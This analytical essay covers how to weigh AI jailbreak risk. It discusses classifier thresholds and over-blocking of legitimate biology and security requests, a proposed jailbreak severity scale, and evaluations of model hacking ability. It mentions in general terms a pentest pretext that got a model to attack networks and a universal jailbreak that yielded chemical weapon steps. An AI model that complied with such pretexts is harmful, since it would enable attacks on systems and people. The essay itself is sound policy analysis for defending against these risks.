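David C's rule is that a system may be a bad place for an LLM if its security can't tolerate the remaining risk. Whether a risk is tolerable depends on what happens after an attack succeeds. If a shopping assistant, a hospital agent and a model with expert knowledge of biology each face 10,000 attacks a year, and 1% succeed, each will have about a hundred successful attacks a year.

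The shopping assistant can offer discounts of up to $30, so a hundred successful attacks a year cost the shop at most $3,000, and the shop can cancel some of the orders. Cutting the success rate to 0.001% would save nearly all of that money, but it isn't worth doing if it costs more than $3,000 or drives away customers.

The hospital agent reads patients' records, drafts letters and proposes prescriptions, so a hundred successful attacks could mean a hundred leaked records or wrong doses. The hospital can correct a wrong dose if somebody notices in time, but it can't make a leaked diagnosis secret again. At a success rate of 0.001%, it would expect one successful attack every ten years, which might be acceptable. The hospital could also make the agent much safer without changing the underlying model, by limiting the agent's permissions so that a successful attack does less harm. For example,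 it could have a pharmacist approve every prescription and give the agent only the record of the patient it is working on.

For the biology model, a hundred successes might mean that a hundred people got expert help with a weapon. Most of them would probably fail, because they would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. But one who succeeded could kill a very large number of people, and the developer couldn't withdraw the instructions. Even at a success rate of 0.001%, the chance of at least one successful attack within a year is almost 10%. Since limits on tools don't help, the developer has to make successful attacks much rarer still, restrict who can use the model, or remove the model's ability to give this help.

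Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) similarly compares a customer service chatbot with an agent that has autonomous access to a company's production systems. The same jailbreak creates completely different risks in each. A buyer therefore needs to know what harm a successful attack could do in their own system, as well as the attack rate measured on the model.

### The safety margin and its price

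A classifier in effect gives each request a danger score and blocks everything above a threshold. One way to lower the success rate of attacks is to lower this threshold, which widens the safety margin of probably harmless requests that the classifier also blocks. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin gives the developer room for error. A user who disguises a request slightly may get past the classifier, but only with a request that was harmless anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do something specific that the classifiers are meant to prevent.

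Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They should also block "high-risk dual use", which includes a lot of ordinary professional work, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it. Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, falls largely within the margin, so the classifiers block a large fraction of it. Benign uses, such as debugging, should get through, although some don't.

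Lowering a classifier's threshold for blocking questions stops more dangerous ones, but also more harmless ones. Suppose a model receives a million questions about biology, of which 100 are dangerous. With a high threshold, the classifier blocks 95 of the dangerous questions and 1% of the harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it blocks 99 of the dangerous questions and 5% of the harmless ones. The change stops four more dangerous questions and about 40,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one. That would be absurd for the shopping assistant, but it may be worthwhile if one of the four could lead to a biological weapon.

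Anthropic went further than this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it did so because its tests showed the model could significantly help someone develop a weapon. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August, after rewriting the rules it uses to train the classifier, Anthropic cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Most of the earlier refusals were therefore avoidable, at least with two more months of work.

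Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still couldn't use Fable 5 for their work, because useful and dangerous research often look alike. Anthropic's example is the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating parts of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash.

The margin inconveniences users less than outright refusals would, because a weaker model answers the blocked requests, but it can still be irritating. Resilient Cyber's writer triggered a classifier while looking for research on jailbreaks for an article, and was switched to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes Fable 5's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

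Developers can also decide that a defence would block too many legitimate requests. The security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing its defences. The Star reports that LayerX told Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it might have stopped some criminals, but also companies really testing their own networks. Identity checks are a better solution for such requests, since the text alone isn't enough to distinguish a tester from a criminal.

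### A scale for jailbreaks

If a developer can't prevent every jailbreak, it has to decide which ones are urgent. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the scale it was developing with other companies, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What gives a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers far beyond the tools they already have, so that even experts work much faster |
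| Breadth | The same technique works for many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique needs little effort or skill to turn it into a working attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

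*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak reveals a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, or if nobody can repair the weakness soon.

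Capability gain depends on when the jailbreak happens. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging library used by a huge number of Java programs. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so attackers would gain nothing from the same jailbreak, and it would rate CJS-0.

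This makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it can leave companies with no reason to improve weak safeguards. Suppose ten companies sell models with the same dangerous ability and equally weak safeguards. A jailbreak of any one model scores zero on the scale, because attackers could get the same help from the other nine. Yet the public would be safer if all ten companies improved their safeguards.

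The scale would also have favoured Anthropic in its dispute with the government. In Anthropic's own tests, other models could do the same work, so the capability gain of Amazon's jailbreak was probably zero and the scale would rate it only "informational". That rating may be right, but Anthropic's interest in it is a good reason not to leave the scoring to the developer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work in AI safety, object to developers grading the severity of jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules they don't publish. A company that boasts about its safeguards has an incentive to call a serious jailbreak minor. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several leading developers and reports that the developers listen but dispute how severe its findings are. Barton-Cooper once emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model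 had given clear steps for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

They nevertheless support the new scale, because a published rule at least lets outsiders check a developer's score. They also want an independent organisation to collect and grade reports. Until one exists, they propose letting researchers appeal to an outside expert and having developers publish how often they overrule that expert. Resilient Cyber, which covers software security, likewise doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates.

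These criticisms seem right. The rule against lowering a score doesn't help much if the company picks the four numbers that go into it. But having no scale would be worse, since a developer could then call any jailbreak minor without having to explain why.

Anthropic's scale also leaves out what a particular company's agent can reach, so a hospital can't tell from a CJS level alone whether its patients are at risk. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, on which Anthropic modelled its proposal, has a similar limit. Security teams have long used it to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10, but the score leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw and what the affected computer does. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing repairs by this score alone was no better than choosing them at random. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has since replaced the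 repair rules it based on the score with a method that uses such facts.

### Stronger models and free alternatives

A jailbreak gives the attacker whatever the safeguards blocked, which becomes more valuable as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this improvement on its hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

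*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The test network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so a well-guarded company would be harder to break into.

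AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results indicate roughly what a universal jailbreak of those safeguards would unlock, not what an ordinary customer can do. If a jailbreak takes ten times as much effort to find but is a hundred times as valuable, attackers have more reason to look for one. A falling attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a new model is safer than the old one.

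Open-weight models can make a jailbreak less valuable, because an attacker has no need to jailbreak a commercial model if a free one can do the same job. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity in October. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. The gap in general abilities is smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put it at 93 days on 3 December.

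These models often come with few safeguards, and anyone can remove the ones they have. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test in which GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it received. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

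So the safeguards on a leading model mostly protect a lead of several months, which is worth protecting for now. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer, couldn't solve Zero Energy, so GLM-5.3, with the abilities of a model from the spring, presumably couldn't either. A jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore give a criminal abilities that no free model has. If the gap stays at six or seven months, free models will match Astra's hacking skills by about the middle of 2027. The jailbreak would then give a criminal little extra, although the world would be no safer. Users whose requests are refused because of a large safety margin would also get less protection in return.

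It is still uncertain what will happen when free models catch up. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls warnings of disaster if criminals got a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking skills. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached that level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of serious harm. "Black October", a wave of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, followed. Lambert still expected an expensive period of repairs rather than a catastrophe, but admitted being nervous about that prediction.

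Lambert's main reason is that an attack needs several things to go right. Someone with a working Firefox attack still has to build a website and get people to visit it before they update their browsers. This suggests that defenders can usually recover from a single successful jailbreak for hacking, especially if they use the months of lead time to repair their software. The evidence covers only a few weeks, and it doesn't apply to biology, where the equivalent of a software update is a vaccine.
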